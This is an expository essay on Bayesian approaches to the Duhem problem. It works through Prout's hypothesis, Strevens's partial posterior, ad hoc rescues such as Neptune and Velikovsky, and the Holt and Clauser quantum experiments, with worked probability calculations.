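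Other elements supported T less. *The Duhem Problem* mentions boron, which chemists measured at 0.829 on a scale where hydrogen is 0.125. This makes boron 6.63 times as heavy as hydrogen, more than a third of a unit from the nearest whole number. If errors cluster around whole numbers, a value that far away should be rarer than it would be without any pattern, so the ratio would probably be below 1 instead of 2.

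Prout's hypothesis also survives for a different reason than Newton's theory did, namely that the chemist had substantial doubts about A beforehand. In the lunar case, hardly any rival could explain the result if A was true. Here the main rival, that atomic weights follow no pattern, makes 35.83 equally likely whether the measurements are accurate or faulty. If the chemist had given A a prior of 0.95 and kept the other inputs, the Bayes factor would have been 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the probability of T would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.47.

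The calculation treats T and A as independent, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann criticized in 2003. According to Hermann, Howson replied that independence is reasonable in this case and only makes the arithmetic easier. *The Duhem Problem* raises the related objection that the evidence for whole-number weights came from the same sort of equipment and methods as the awkward figure for chlorine, so measurements good enough to support Prout should also have been good enough to count against him. This is only partly right, because rough measurements can show that many weights lie near whole numbers without being precise enough to show that chlorine's is not exactly 36. But a chemist who decides that the measurements are badly wrong should also lose some of the confidence in T that she got from them, and the calculation omits this loss.

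### How chemists gave the hypothesis up

In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860), the Belgian chemist Jean Stas wrote that almost everyone in England accepted Prout's hypothesis, largely because of Thomson's experiments. Chemists in Germany and France did not, he wrote, because they trusted Berzelius, who had concluded that atomic weights have no simple relation to one another.

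Suppose a chemist doubted T but trusted the analyst, and so gave T a prior of 0.3 and A a prior of 0.95. With Howson and Urbach's likelihoods, the chlorine result would lower these to 0.04 and 0.91. She and the English chemist would draw opposite conclusions from the same figure without either making an arithmetical mistake. *The Duhem Problem* criticises Howson and Urbach for choosing 0.9 even though they knew about the sceptics. The criticism is unfair because they were describing Prout and Thomson, not chemists in general. Even so, 0.9 may be too high for Prout himself. Stas thought Prout published the idea anonymously because he had so little faith in it.

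Doubts grew in England too. Edward Turner tested the hypothesis in 1833 at the invitation of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and concluded that it was not exact, as did Frederick Penny of Glasgow in 1839. Then Stas and his teacher Jean-Baptiste Dumas found that carbon's weight agreed with the hypothesis. In the early 1840s Jean Charles de Marignac of Geneva found that chlorine fit only if the unit was half of hydrogen's weight, though he thought experimental error could explain the deviations of silver, potassium and several other elements.

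Marignac's result counted against T more than the earlier value of 35.83 had. A weight near 35.5 is about as far from a whole number as possible, so faulty measurements of a true whole number should seldom produce it. The likelihood that Howson and Urbach set at 0.02 should now be below 0.01. Chemists also had more reason to trust the measurement, because even Berzelius praised Marignac's skill.

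Stas began his research with "almost absolute confidence" in Prout. He measured the weight of each element by several methods and against several other elements. At first the results conflicted. Lead agreed with Prout when he compared it with carbon, but not with nitrogen or sulphur. He reasoned that a figure is very probably accurate if different methods keep giving it, and that when they disagree, a careful study of the experiments can show where the error is. This is a way to test A without relying on an opinion about T. By 1860 he was certain that Prout's law was an illusion.

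Without such tests, a believer could have held on to T much longer. Suppose A is a single claim about all the early measurements. After the chlorine result, T can be true only if A is false, so a second result of the same kind has a probability of 0.02 if T is true and 0.01 if T is false. That second result would double the odds on T. To refute T, chemists needed new methods that they had separate reasons to trust.

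The explanation came in the twentieth century with the discovery of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37. Chemists could not separate them, so they measured the average. The Linda Hall Library gives its modern value as 35.45. Prout was right to suspect that atoms have common building blocks, and individual isotopes do have weights close to whole numbers. But his hypothesis was about the weights of elements as chemists measured them, and it is false as he stated it.

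A was false as well, because 35.83 was not an accurate figure. The true case was therefore the bottom row of the table, to which the chemist gave a probability of only 0.049. Her defence of Prout's hypothesis was still reasonable given what she believed at the time, but it depended on a high prior for T that later evidence did not support.

### Priors as premises

Howson and Urbach are personalists, which means they take a probability to be one person's degree of belief. They require that person's degrees of belief to obey the probability calculus, but they have no general rule for choosing a prior. To critics who find this too subjective, they reply that deductive logic has the same limitation. Logic determines what follows from a set of premises without supplying the premises, and nobody concludes that logic is a matter of taste. They treat priors as premises, so anyone who starts with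 0.9 for T, 0.6 for A and the three likelihoods must arrive at a posterior probability of 0.878 for T.

If two chemists update correctly and still reach different posteriors, they must have started from different probabilities, and they can look for the one that explains their disagreement. Thomson and the Continental chemists disagreed partly about how far to trust the measurements, which further experiments could settle.

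Howson later took the comparison between priors and premises further. Strevens (2012) explains in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that Howson came to regard Bayesianism as a framework for consistently applying one's "inductive commitments", such as the belief that nature is uniform, rather than as a source of those commitments. Strevens thinks the comparison works for some priors but not all. A person could well take as a premise how much more probable it is that all ravens are black than that half of them are. But she must also decide how much more probable it is that all ravens are black than that those observed before the year 3000 are black and the rest white. Strevens argues that this second choice determines how she learns from experience at all, so it belongs to inductive logic and is more than a premise.

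If priors are premises, then calling a conclusion "reasonable" means only that it follows from what the person already believed. Howson and Urbach sometimes claim more than this, taking their success with cases like Prout's to show that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct". Mayo objects that being able to reconstruct an episode does not show this. She has a point, because someone who is free to choose the priors could reconstruct the opposite verdict just as easily.

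### When a rescue is respectable

Keeping T means giving up A, which scientists usually replace. In an ad hoc rescue, they choose the new assumption, A′, because it reconciles T with the result. Howson and Urbach's example, as Hermann retells it, concerns the theory that environment alone determines how well people do on intelligence tests. A group of Inuit scored well, although on that theory their way of life should have held them back. The biologist Peter Medawar suggested that life in an igloo offers the right mixture of shelter, security and close contact to do well on such tests. Most people find this much less convincing than the suggestion that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus.

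Karl Popper and Lakatos explained the difference by requiring T and A′ together to make new predictions that scientists can test independently. The planet hypothesis did so, because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. Howson and Urbach think this rule is wrong. In one of their counterexamples, someone believes an urn contains only white balls. She draws a ball at random 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets 4,950 red and 5,050 white. She can reasonably conclude that about half the balls are red, even though she adopted this view to fit the draws and has no other evidence for it.

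They also argue that the rule makes the verdict depend on the order in which people think of things. To apply this to chlorine, suppose a chemist expects 36, but she finds 35.83 and adopts an A′ that yields 35.83 and predicts nothing else. A colleague has an instrument that shows only whether the value is 36. He learns that it is not, thinks of the same A′, predicts 35.83 and is right. Both now have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, yet the rule allows his rescue but not hers.

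Howson and Urbach argue that the probability calculus better distinguishes reasonable defences of a theory from unreasonable ones. The probability that T and A′ are both true can never exceed the probability of A′ alone. If the igloo story is improbable, so is any defence of the theory that includes it. By contrast, an unseen planet was plausible before anyone observed Neptune, because astronomers had discovered Uranus only decades earlier.

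New evidence still helps, and the calculus gives the amount. Suppose T and A′ together imply a further result, F. Then:

P(T, A′ | E, F) = P(T, A′ | E) / P(F | E)

If F had a probability of only 0.1 before anyone checked, finding it makes the combination ten times as probable. If F is just the result of repeating the earlier experiment in another town, it was already almost certain, so finding it barely raises the combination's probability. Popper's rule requires the new evidence to be independent but gives no measure of how much support it provides.

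The calculus also separates the defence of T from the defence of any particular A′. In the chlorine table, the 0.878 for "T true, A false" covers every way in which the measurements could have gone wrong. Prout's correction to the density of hydrogen chloride is only one of these. If a chemist thought it had one chance in twenty of being the right one, the probability of T together with that correction would be about 0.044. She could reasonably go on believing Prout's hypothesis while doubting every specific excuse for the chlorine figure. (Strevens has a different account of what a rescue does for T.)

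A successful prediction can also depend on a doubtful auxiliary. Howson and Urbach imagine that chemists had kept reporting exact whole numbers from instruments everyone knew were crude. Readers would have suspected that someone had adjusted the results. Adjusted results would be whole numbers whether T was true or false, so the reports would hardly have raised T's probability. The column of corrected weights in Prout's paper has the same weakness as evidence, although he openly printed the experimental values beside it.

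In the late 1850s Dumas tried to save the hypothesis by changing T itself. He proposed that atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's weight, or of a half or a quarter of it. This is more probable than Prout's version, because it is true whenever Prout's is and in many other cases. But a matching measurement supports it less, because a match is more likely to happen by chance. Suppose measurements can be wrong by up to 0.05 either way. If weights followed no pattern, one in ten would fall that close to a whole number, and four in ten that close to a multiple of a quarter. A match would therefore multiply the odds on Prout's version by up to 10 and on Dumas's by at most 2.5. Stas tested both versions and rejected them.

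## Strevens: isolating the blame due to the failure itself

Dorling's astronomer and Howson and Urbach's chemist start from the same priors, 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, and both face a result that T and A together rule out. But the astronomer's probability for A falls to 0.003, and the chemist's only to 0.073. Since the refutation is the same in both cases, the difference must come from what else the results show. The astronomer also learns that the Moon behaves in a way that hardly any rival to Newton's theory could explain without appealing to the tides, while the chemist learns nothing comparable about chlorine.

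Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that a solution to the Duhem problem should separate two effects of E. E shows that T and A are not both true, and it may also bear on T or A in some other way. The standard calculation combines both effects in a single number.

### What else a result can reveal

Strevens imagines a scientist, Newstein, who has argued for T and, in separate work, has predicted E, which most of his colleagues thought unlikely. (He evidently rejects A.) When E is observed, his colleagues learn that T and A are not both true, which counts against T. They also learn that Newstein is a better judge than they had thought, which counts in favour of everything he has argued for, including T. If they rely heavily on his judgement, their probability for T may even rise.

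Such a rise would be reasonable, and Bayes' theorem easily accounts for it, but it has nothing to do with dividing blame between T and A. Strevens calls influences like this Newstein effects, and they need not involve anyone's reputation. For example, T might also yield a prediction about E when combined with a quite different set of auxiliaries.

He also thinks the standard calculation begs the question against people who say the Duhem problem has no solution. T and A together give E a probability of zero, and anyone who understands them can agree on that. T alone fixes no probability for E, so to get a posterior for T, the Bayesian has to supply P(E | T) from her own opinions about what would happen if A were false. A sceptic who denies that E bears on T in any definite way will not accept that number. Strevens also complains that the standard approach does not explain what makes a rescue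 good. It only describes a good rescue as one in which T's probability hardly falls and the new auxiliary's rises a lot.

### The partial posterior

Strevens therefore asks what a person's probability for T would be if E affected it only by refuting T and A together. Imagine that an infallible source tells her that T and A are not both true, and tells her nothing else. Her new probability for T is what Strevens calls the *partial posterior*, written here as Q(T):

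Q(T) = P(T | not-(T and A))

If T is true and the pair is not, then A must be false. The definition of conditional probability therefore gives:

Q(T) = P(T and not-A) / P(not-(T and A))

The probability that both are true is P(A | T) × P(T). Taking this away from P(T) leaves the top of the fraction, P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)]. Taking it away from 1 leaves the bottom. So:

Q(T) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(A | T) × P(T)]

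The partial posterior for A has the same form, with T and A swapped. If T and A are independent, P(A | T) is just P(A), and the familiar priors give:

Q(T) = 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.36 / 0.46 = 0.78

Q(A) = 0.6 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.06 / 0.46 = 0.13

The remaining 0.09 is the probability that both are false. The calculation uses no likelihoods. The news rules out one combination and leaves the relative probabilities of the other three unchanged.

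Since the partial posterior depends only on the priors, it is the same in the Moon and chlorine examples. The table below compares it with the full posteriors calculated earlier. It also includes the two versions of the balcony example, where the forecast had a prior of 0.9 and the thermometer 0.8.

| Case | T, partial | T, full | A, partial | A, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's acceleration | 0.78 | 0.897 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
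| Chlorine | 0.78 | 0.878 | 0.13 | 0.073 |
| Balcony, a faulty thermometer errs either way | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Balcony, a faulty thermometer always reads warm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The odds make it easier to see how the two effects combine. Refuting the pair multiplies the odds on T by P(not-A | T), the probability that A is false if T is true. Everything else in E multiplies them by P(E | T, not-A) / P(E | not-T). For the Moon, the refutation cuts the odds on Newton's theory from 9 to 3.6, and the rest of the evidence raises them by a factor of about 2.4, to 8.74. For chlorine, the refutation also cuts the odds to 3.6, and the clustering of errors around whole numbers then doubles them.

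So Newton's theory lost a good deal of probability from the refutation alone, and regained nearly all of it because its rivals did so badly. Strevens would call that recovery a Newstein effect, although it isn't odd in the way the original example is. Astronomers had good reason to ask what else could produce the acceleration, and their question was about gravity and had little to do with anyone's reputation. Treating the recovery as a Newstein effect is probably the least comfortable consequence of his approach, because it puts what Dorling considered the central part of the case outside the Duhem problem.

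### How the losses divide

The formula shows how much probability each member of the pair loses. Subtracting Q(T) from P(T) and simplifying gives:

P(T) − Q(T) = P(not-T) × P(T and A) / P(not-(T and A))

The formula for A is the same, with P(not-A) in place of P(not-T). T and A therefore lose probability in proportion to how much the person doubted each beforehand. If the priors are 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, the doubts are 0.1 and 0.4, so A loses four times as much probability as T (0.47 against 0.12).

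The same rule covers larger groups of assumptions, which matters because real predictions rarely depend on just one auxiliary. Suppose the woman on the balcony also gives a probability of 0.95 to having read the scale correctly, and treats all three assumptions as independent. If she learns only that they are not all true, her probability for the forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.68, for the thermometer from 0.8 to 0.37, and for her reading of the scale from 0.95 to 0.84. These drops are proportional to her initial doubts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05.

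The more probable member of a pair thus always takes less of the blame. Strevens compares this to the Matthew effect, a sociologist's name for the tendency of credit to go to people who already have plenty of it. A refutation greatly lowers the probability of a hypothesis that was already doubtful, but barely lowers that of one that was nearly certain. He admits that this is a platitude, but thinks it worth deriving because Quine and others had made it seem doubtful by the middle of the twentieth century.

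If T and A have equal priors, they lose equal amounts. This agrees with the claim in Dietrich and Honenberger's *Duhem's problem revisited* (2018) that logic alone can never justify unequal blame. They distinguish Duhem's purely logical problem, which they consider unsolvable, from an "epistemic" one in which scientists know something about how trustworthy each assumption is. They survey a range of proposed solutions, including Strevens's, and find that most work by adding information of this sort. Strevens adds less than Dorling did, since he does without the likelihoods. But he still needs the priors, so his formula will not persuade a sceptic who refuses to compare the credibility of T and A at all.

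How much a refutation lowers a person's confidence in T also depends on how firmly they believed A. The table gives Q(T) for one person who started at 0.9 and another who started at 0.5, assuming T and A are independent.

| Auxiliary, prior | T, from 0.9 | T, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

When the prior for A is low, a failed prediction is only weak evidence against T, because the person already half expected the failure. When the prior for A is 0.99, even someone who was 90 per cent sure of T should abandon it, unless E supports T in some other way. A high prior protects T only if the prior for A is noticeably lower.

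### Results that fall short of a refutation

Many theories assign probabilities to outcomes instead of making definite predictions. Suppose T is the hypothesis that a new drug helps nine in ten correctly diagnosed patients, and A is the assumption that the clinic diagnosed its patients correctly. If only six of the first ten recover, T and A are less likely to both be true, but they still could be, because the patients may have been unlucky.

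Strevens extends his method to these cases. Let *x* be the new probability that T and A are both true, once the person has taken account of how well the pair predicted E. If E affects T only through the pair, then:

New probability of T = P(T) + [*x* − P(T and A)] × P(not-T) / P(not-(T and A))

A refutation is the special case in which *x* is zero. T and A both become less probable if *x* is lower than the pair's old probability, and more probable if it is higher. If the drug result halves the pair's probability from 0.54 to 0.27, T falls from 0.9 to 0.84 and A from 0.6 to 0.37. If a better result instead raises the pair's probability to 0.81, T rises to 0.96 and A to 0.83.

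This pattern no longer holds once Newstein effects are included. A successful prediction can then lower the probability of T while raising that of T and A together, because E may support A but count against T for some unrelated reason. Strevens wanted conditions under which the probabilities of T and A would each rise and fall with that of their conjunction, and the partial posterior provides them.

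It also shows that good results, like bad ones, affect T more when the auxiliary is secure. For someone who gives T a prior of 0.5 and A a prior of 0.2, a result that raises the probability of the pair by half moves T to 0.53, and one that halves it moves T to 0.47. If A has a prior of 0.9 instead, T moves to 0.70 or 0.30. So when a scientist improves her instruments, a bad result should lower her confidence in her theory more, and a good result should raise it more.

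### Why T and A are rarely independent

Strevens does not share Dorling's confidence that T and A are independent. People sometimes defend independence by saying that T is an abstract theory and A is a particular fact about, say, an instrument, so neither bears on the other. Strevens thinks this might be true before any evidence comes in, though he doubts even that. For example, a person's opinions about how the planets could be arranged probably depend on what she believes about the laws governing their motion.

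Strevens argues that T and A are almost never independent once some evidence has come in. Scientists have usually relied on A in earlier tests of T. If they discover that A is false, those tests lose much of their credibility, and T's probability should go down to the extent that the tests had supported it. But if T and A were independent, learning that A is false would not change T's probability.

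Howson and Urbach's chlorine calculation left out this loss of confidence in T. Strevens's formula can include it because it uses P(A | T) where Dorling used P(A). If P(A | T) were 0.65 instead of 0.6, Q(T) would be 0.76 instead of 0.78 and Q(A) would be 0.04 instead of 0.13.

Dropping independence creates a difficulty. The claim that a secure auxiliary makes results count for more is strictly a claim about P(A | T), which can be high even when P(A) is low. Strevens answers that the two typically rise and fall together, since whatever makes A more plausible generally also makes it more plausible given T.

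Strevens hardly needs the assumption for a well-established theory. If T has probability 0.9 and A has probability 0.6, the probability that both are true must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so Q(T) must lie between 0.75 and 0.80, however closely T and A are connected. If T has probability 0.5, with A still at 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and Q(T) can be anywhere from 0.44 down to 0. Someone who is unsure about a theory therefore has to think much harder about its connection to its auxiliaries than someone who is already convinced of it.

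### When the partial posterior is close to the real one

A person who has seen E should use all of it. Strevens does not recommend ignoring Newstein effects where they exist, so the partial posterior can guide her beliefs only if it is close to the full one. The two are related by:

P(T | E) = Q(T) × P(E | T, not-A) / P(E | not-(T and A))

The approximation is good if the ratio on the right is close to 1, which means that E is about as probable when T is true and A is false as it is on average over all the surviving combinations. For A's partial posterior to be accurate too, the same must hold with T and A swapped. Both ratios are exactly 1 if all three surviving combinations give E the same likelihood. This is why the partial and full posteriors agree for the thermometer that always reads warm when faulty, where the likelihood is 1 in every surviving row.

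The likelihoods can be low, as long as E does not favour one surviving combination over the others. If each combination made E a one-in-a-million event, the ratio would still be 1. A person can often judge that E favours none of them, even if she could never put a figure on any of the likelihoods.

Strevens thinks this holds in the usual historical cases. The irregularities in Uranus's orbit counted against Newton's theory because they conflicted with what the theory implied for the known planets, and he sees no other way they bore on it. He anticipates the objection that judging this already requires tracing how evidence affects T separately from A, which the sceptic denies anyone can do. He concedes the point against the informal version of his argument and relies on a more careful statement of the conditions in the 2001 paper.

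Gershman uses Strevens's formula to model how ordinary people hold on to beliefs, and he points out that it rests on a strong assumption. In his version, E must be practically certain if T is true and A is false. An unspecified fault in A could have led to many different results, so it is not obvious why E should be certain. Gershman suggests that people expect only a few auxiliaries to be at work, each with definite effects, and that after seeing E they concentrate on the few that would have produced it.

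He cites some evidence for both expectations. When experimenters asked people to think up number concepts, such as the prime numbers, for the range from 1 to 1,000, 83 per cent of the suggestions covered a fifth of the range or less. When four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, they inferred that something hidden was blocking it. These studies may help explain why people find excuses for their theories so convincing, but they do not show that the people are right, and they concern only the alternatives to A. The formula also requires the rivals to T to make E just as likely, and they certainly did not in the case of the Moon.

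### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens uses the partial posterior to sort good ad hoc rescues from bad ones. In what he calls a *glorious* rescue, A deserved most of the blame, and the scientist was right to replace it with A′. In a *desperate* rescue, T deserved the blame, and the scientist replaces A only to put off giving up T. His favourite example of a glorious rescue is the discovery of Neptune.

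Blame in that case fell first on the observations. Several astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel identified it as a planet in 1781. The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not fit their positions and the modern ones into a single orbit, so he used only the modern ones in the tables he published in 1821. Adams writes in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* that the tables began to go wrong within a very few years. By the mid-1840s the error was more than two minutes of arc and growing. Adams saw no further reason to distrust the old observations, most of which supported one another.

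That left the law of gravity and the list of planets. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected the law. *Mathematical discovery of planets*, in the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics archive, describes his view that gravity might stop following the inverse-square law at very great distances. Adams wrote in 1847 that the law was "too firmly established for this to be admitted till every other hypothesis had failed". By contrast, nobody had strong grounds for thinking that Uranus was the outermost planet.

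Suppose, with invented figures, that an astronomer assigned priors of 0.99 to Newton's theory and 0.8 to A, the assumption that no undiscovered planet was large enough to matter. The partial posteriors are 0.95 for the theory and 0.04 for A, so she should start looking for a planet.

She should not yet believe in any particular one. Howson and Urbach explained bad rescues by the low probability of the new auxiliary, A′, and they thought an unseen planet plausible enough. Strevens points out that Adams and Le Verrier needed an unseen planet of a certain mass on a certain orbit, which was improbable beforehand. The improbability of A′ therefore cannot be what makes a rescue desperate. Its convenience cannot be either, since the new planet was as convenient for Newton's theory as any excuse could be.

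He explains that such an improbable planet became nearly certain because A had a lot of probability to lose, and the alternatives to A had to gain whatever it lost. Most of them could not account for the motion of Uranus any better than A could, so the probability went to the few that did.

Continuing with the invented figures, suppose the planet Adams described, within a reasonable margin, had a prior of 0.001. The refutation alone raises this to about 0.005. But suppose also that this planet and Newton's theory together imply the observed wanderings, and that every other surviving combination gave that pattern a probability of 1 in 10,000. The joint probability of the planet and Newton's theory is then 0.98, and the probability of Newton's theory rises to 0.999.

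Almost all of the rise comes from the exact pattern of the wanderings, which the partial posterior leaves out. In Strevens's own favourite case, then, the partial posterior fits only the early stage, when astronomers knew something was wrong but not what could cause it. Once Adams and Le Verrier had done their calculations, the result supported Newton's theory. Adams wrote that earlier discrepancies of this kind had ended up confirming the law of gravitation, and that he had felt convinced this one would too.

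John Herschel, William's son, told a meeting in Southampton on 10 September 1846 that astronomers could already feel the planet's movements "with a certainty hardly inferior to that of ocular demonstration". Johann Galle found it in Berlin thirteen days later, after searching for less than half an hour. Others had been much less sure. MacTutor quotes James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, who began looking that July even though success "appeared very doubtful" to him. It also reports that the Paris Observatory gave up after a brief search.

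Strevens illustrates a desperate rescue with an example from Howson and Urbach. In *Worlds in Collision*, the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that giant comets had passed close to the Earth in ancient times and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea. These comets should have caused upheavals everywhere, but the surviving records describe only isolated miracles. Velikovsky replied that the events were so terrible that humanity had repressed the memory of them.

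Here T is Velikovsky's story about the comets, and A is the assumption that whole peoples do not forget such things. Most readers thought T improbable and A close to certain. Someone with a prior of 0.05 for T and 0.99 for A would have a posterior of about 0.0005 for T. Velikovsky himself may have been much more confident in T than in A, and Strevens allows that he was perhaps not irrational. With priors of 0.95 for T and 0.5 for A, his posterior for T would be 0.90. Rejecting A to save T is therefore desperate given his readers' priors but reasonable given his own, and the formula cannot settle whose prior for T was right.

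Strevens also discusses a dispute that was unresolved when he wrote. The motions of galaxies fit the theory of gravity only if about 90 per cent of a typical galaxy's mass is unseen dark matter. Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the theory instead, for bodies whose acceleration is extremely small. Most physicists preferred dark matter but did not regard Milgrom's supporters as cranks. Strevens's account makes sense of both attitudes. The theory of gravity was very well supported, while the assumption that galaxies contain little except what astronomers can see had much less support. But there was still room to disagree about how well either had been tested on the scale of a galaxy.

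A glorious rescue can also be wrong. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, Newton's theory was as secure as ever, and the discovery of Neptune had given astronomers more reason to suspect an unseen planet. Under Strevens's conditions, Le Verrier could justifiably blame the list of planets again. Gershman notes that Le Verrier died convinced that this unseen planet, Vulcan, existed, and that many astronomers reported seeing it.

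### Fitelson and Waterman's objection

The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005). They argued that assuming E affects T and A only by refuting their conjunction looks like a harmless simplification but entirely determines how the blame is divided.

To compare the blame, one can ask what share of its prior probability each hypothesis keeps. By Bayes' theorem, the share that T keeps is:

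P(T | E) / P(T) = P(E | T) / P(E)

The share that A keeps is P(E | A) / P(E), so in general T keeps a larger share than A if E is more likely given T than given A. Fitelson and Waterman proved that if Strevens's assumption holds for both hypotheses, T keeps a larger share if, and only if, it had the higher prior. The comparison then depends on the priors alone, when it would normally depend on how well each hypothesis accounts for the result.

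A lottery with 11 equally likely tickets, numbered 1 to 11, shows how much the two can differ. T is the claim that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 5 or 11. A is the claim that it is numbered 4 to 9. Each covers six tickets, so each has a prior of 6/11. E is the news that the winning ticket is numbered 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. T and A are both true only if ticket 4 or 5 wins, which E rules out, so E refutes the conjunction of T and A.

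If that were all a person learned, nine tickets would remain. Four of them make T true and four make A true, so both partial posteriors are 4/9. But E also rules out tickets 10 and 11, and ticket 11 makes T true. Of the seven tickets left, three make T true and four make A true, so the actual posteriors are 3/7 and 4/7. Although T and A had equal priors, A is now more probable than T, and slightly more probable than it was before the pair failed.

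Strevens answered later in 2005 that the partial posterior is meant to give roughly the right ratio between what T and A lose, and that a rough estimate can easily put two nearly equal quantities in the wrong order. In the lottery, the method estimates that T and A keep equal shares of their probability, a ratio of 1, while the true ratio is 0.75. This error is enough to change the order of two hypotheses that start out equally probable, but it would not change the order if one had been far more probable than the other.

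The size of the error that his method can tolerate follows from the same algebra:

Share T keeps / share A keeps = [P(not-A | T) / P(not-T | A)] × [P(E | T, not-A) / P(E | A, not-T)]

The first bracket comes from the refutation. The second is the correction for everything else in E, which is 0.75 in the lottery. With independent priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the first bracket is 0.4/0.1, or 4, so A would have to explain E more than four times as well without T as T does without A for the blame to shift to T. The correction is 2 in the chlorine case and 50 in the Moon case, so in both cases it strengthens the verdict against A. In the original balcony example, the first bracket is 2 and the correction is 0.5, so they cancel. The forecast and the thermometer each keep 56 per cent of their prior probability, although she trusted the forecast more.

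In *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem* (2007), Fitelson and Waterman accepted that Strevens's reply was largely useful, but they thought it had not dealt with their most important worries, and they put a revised challenge to him. It is still difficult to know, in a real case, whether the approximation is good enough to trust the comparison. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares Strevens's solution with Dorling's and favors Dorling's.

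Strevens's method is most useful to someone who thinks the correction is probably between, say, a half and two, but who could not justify a number for any single likelihood. If her priors favour T by a wide margin, that is enough reason to suspect A. If she doubts T and A about equally, she cannot use the partial posterior to decide which to suspect, and has to ask how well each would explain the result without the other.

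## Whether prior confidence or rival explanations decide the split

Once a result has ruled out T and A together, T can be true only if A is false, and A can be true only if T is false. To see which of them is now more probable, one compares the combinations "T true, A false" and "T false, A true". Bayes' theorem gives the ratio:

P(T, not-A | E) / P(not-T, A | E) = [P(T, not-A) / P(not-T, A)] × [P(E | T, not-A) / P(E | not-T, A)]

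The first bracket compares how probable the two combinations were beforehand. If T and A are independent, it equals O(T) / O(A). The second bracket compares how likely each combination makes the result.

Dorling's and Strevens's accounts are both cases of this formula. Strevens's rule is exact when the likelihoods are equal, which makes the second bracket 1. In the lunar case the second bracket is 0.05/0.001, or 50, because only 1/50 of the rivals' probability belonged to theories that could account for the acceleration without the tides. The table applies both values to the astronomer's priors, and then to the same priors swapped.

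| T, prior | A, prior | Share of rivals that predict E | Ratio of priors | Ratio of likelihoods | T, posterior | A, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 6 | 50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | all | 6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 1/6 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | all | 1/6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

When all the rivals predict the result, only the priors of T and A matter, and swapping them swaps the posteriors. When 1/50 of the rivals predict it, A ends up far less probable than T whichever of them started ahead. As before, *r* is the likelihood of the result if T is false and A is true, divided by its likelihood if T is true and A is false. T ends up more probable than A if *r* is less than O(T) / O(A). If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, that threshold is 1/6, and when *r* equals 1/6 both end at 0.375.

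So when Dorling says that the most probable hypothesis in a refuted group need not lose the least, he is relying on a small *r*. For crucial experiments between T and its main rival, where *r* is close to 1, his formulas become:

O′(T) = O(T) × P(not-A)

O′(A) = O(A) × P(not-T)

These odds are equivalent to Strevens's partial posteriors for independent T and A, and they appeared nineteen years before his paper. The two men therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about which case is typical, and each argues from a few historical examples.

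### A rival that predicted the exact figure

T fares worse than it does under equal likelihoods if a rival implied the very figure that astronomers observed, as general relativity did for Mercury. If that rival and A are both true, E is certain. If T is true and A is false, an unknown disturbance has to produce the right figure by luck, which had a probability of 1/20 in the lunar case. The ratio of likelihoods is then 1/20. With priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, and no other rivals, the probability of T falls to 0.225 and that of A rises to 0.75.

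Precision therefore makes no difference to a failure only when the rivals would also have needed luck to match the observed figure, which is why it cancels out of the lunar calculation. If a rival implies the figure, a more precise match counts more heavily against T. The formula Dorling later gives for crucial experiments, which sets the likelihood under the rival to 1, has the same consequence.

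### Two experiments on quantum theory

Dorling also describes a pair of experiments in which prior confidence and the likelihoods favored opposite conclusions. The experiments, done in the 1970s, tested quantum theory against local hidden variable theories, which hold that each particle has its own definite properties and that nothing done to a distant partner can affect them. Quantum theory predicts stronger correlations between separated particles than any such theory allows. Richard Holt did not find the stronger correlations, but John Clauser found them using a slightly different apparatus.

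Here T is quantum theory, and A is the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough. Dorling supposes that both men slightly favoured hidden variables, so he gives T a prior of 0.45, and that they trusted Holt's apparatus, so he gives A a prior of 0.8. If quantum theory is false, there are no extra correlations to find. If it is true but the apparatus is too noisy, the noise hides them. Holt's result is therefore certain under every combination except the one it rules out, where T and A are both true, so the remaining likelihoods are equal. T falls from 0.45 to 0.14, and A from 0.8 to 0.69. Although the result had gone the way Holt hoped, he had to allow a 31 per cent chance that his apparatus was not good enough, and Dorling thinks this explains why Holt did not publish.

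Clauser's apparatus was less tested, and Dorling gives it only an even chance of working as intended. He also supposes that Clauser's first results were weak, with a 1 per cent chance of arising by fluke. Even so, these results multiply the odds on quantum theory by about 50 and raise its probability from 0.14 to 0.89. Confidence in Holt's apparatus drops to nearly 0.09 on Dorling's inputs, though he reports 0.07. Clauser's results outweigh Holt's, even though his apparatus is less trusted, because a fault can easily hide a correlation but, on Dorling's assumptions, will hardly ever create one.

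That last assumption is open to question. If a faulty apparatus had a 10 per cent chance of producing spurious correlations, Clauser's result would multiply the odds by only 10, and the probability of quantum theory would end at 0.62. Dorling only suspects that his description of the two men's beliefs is close to the truth. Still, even the weaker figure is enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from the experiment they trusted more.

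### What a high prior does for a theory

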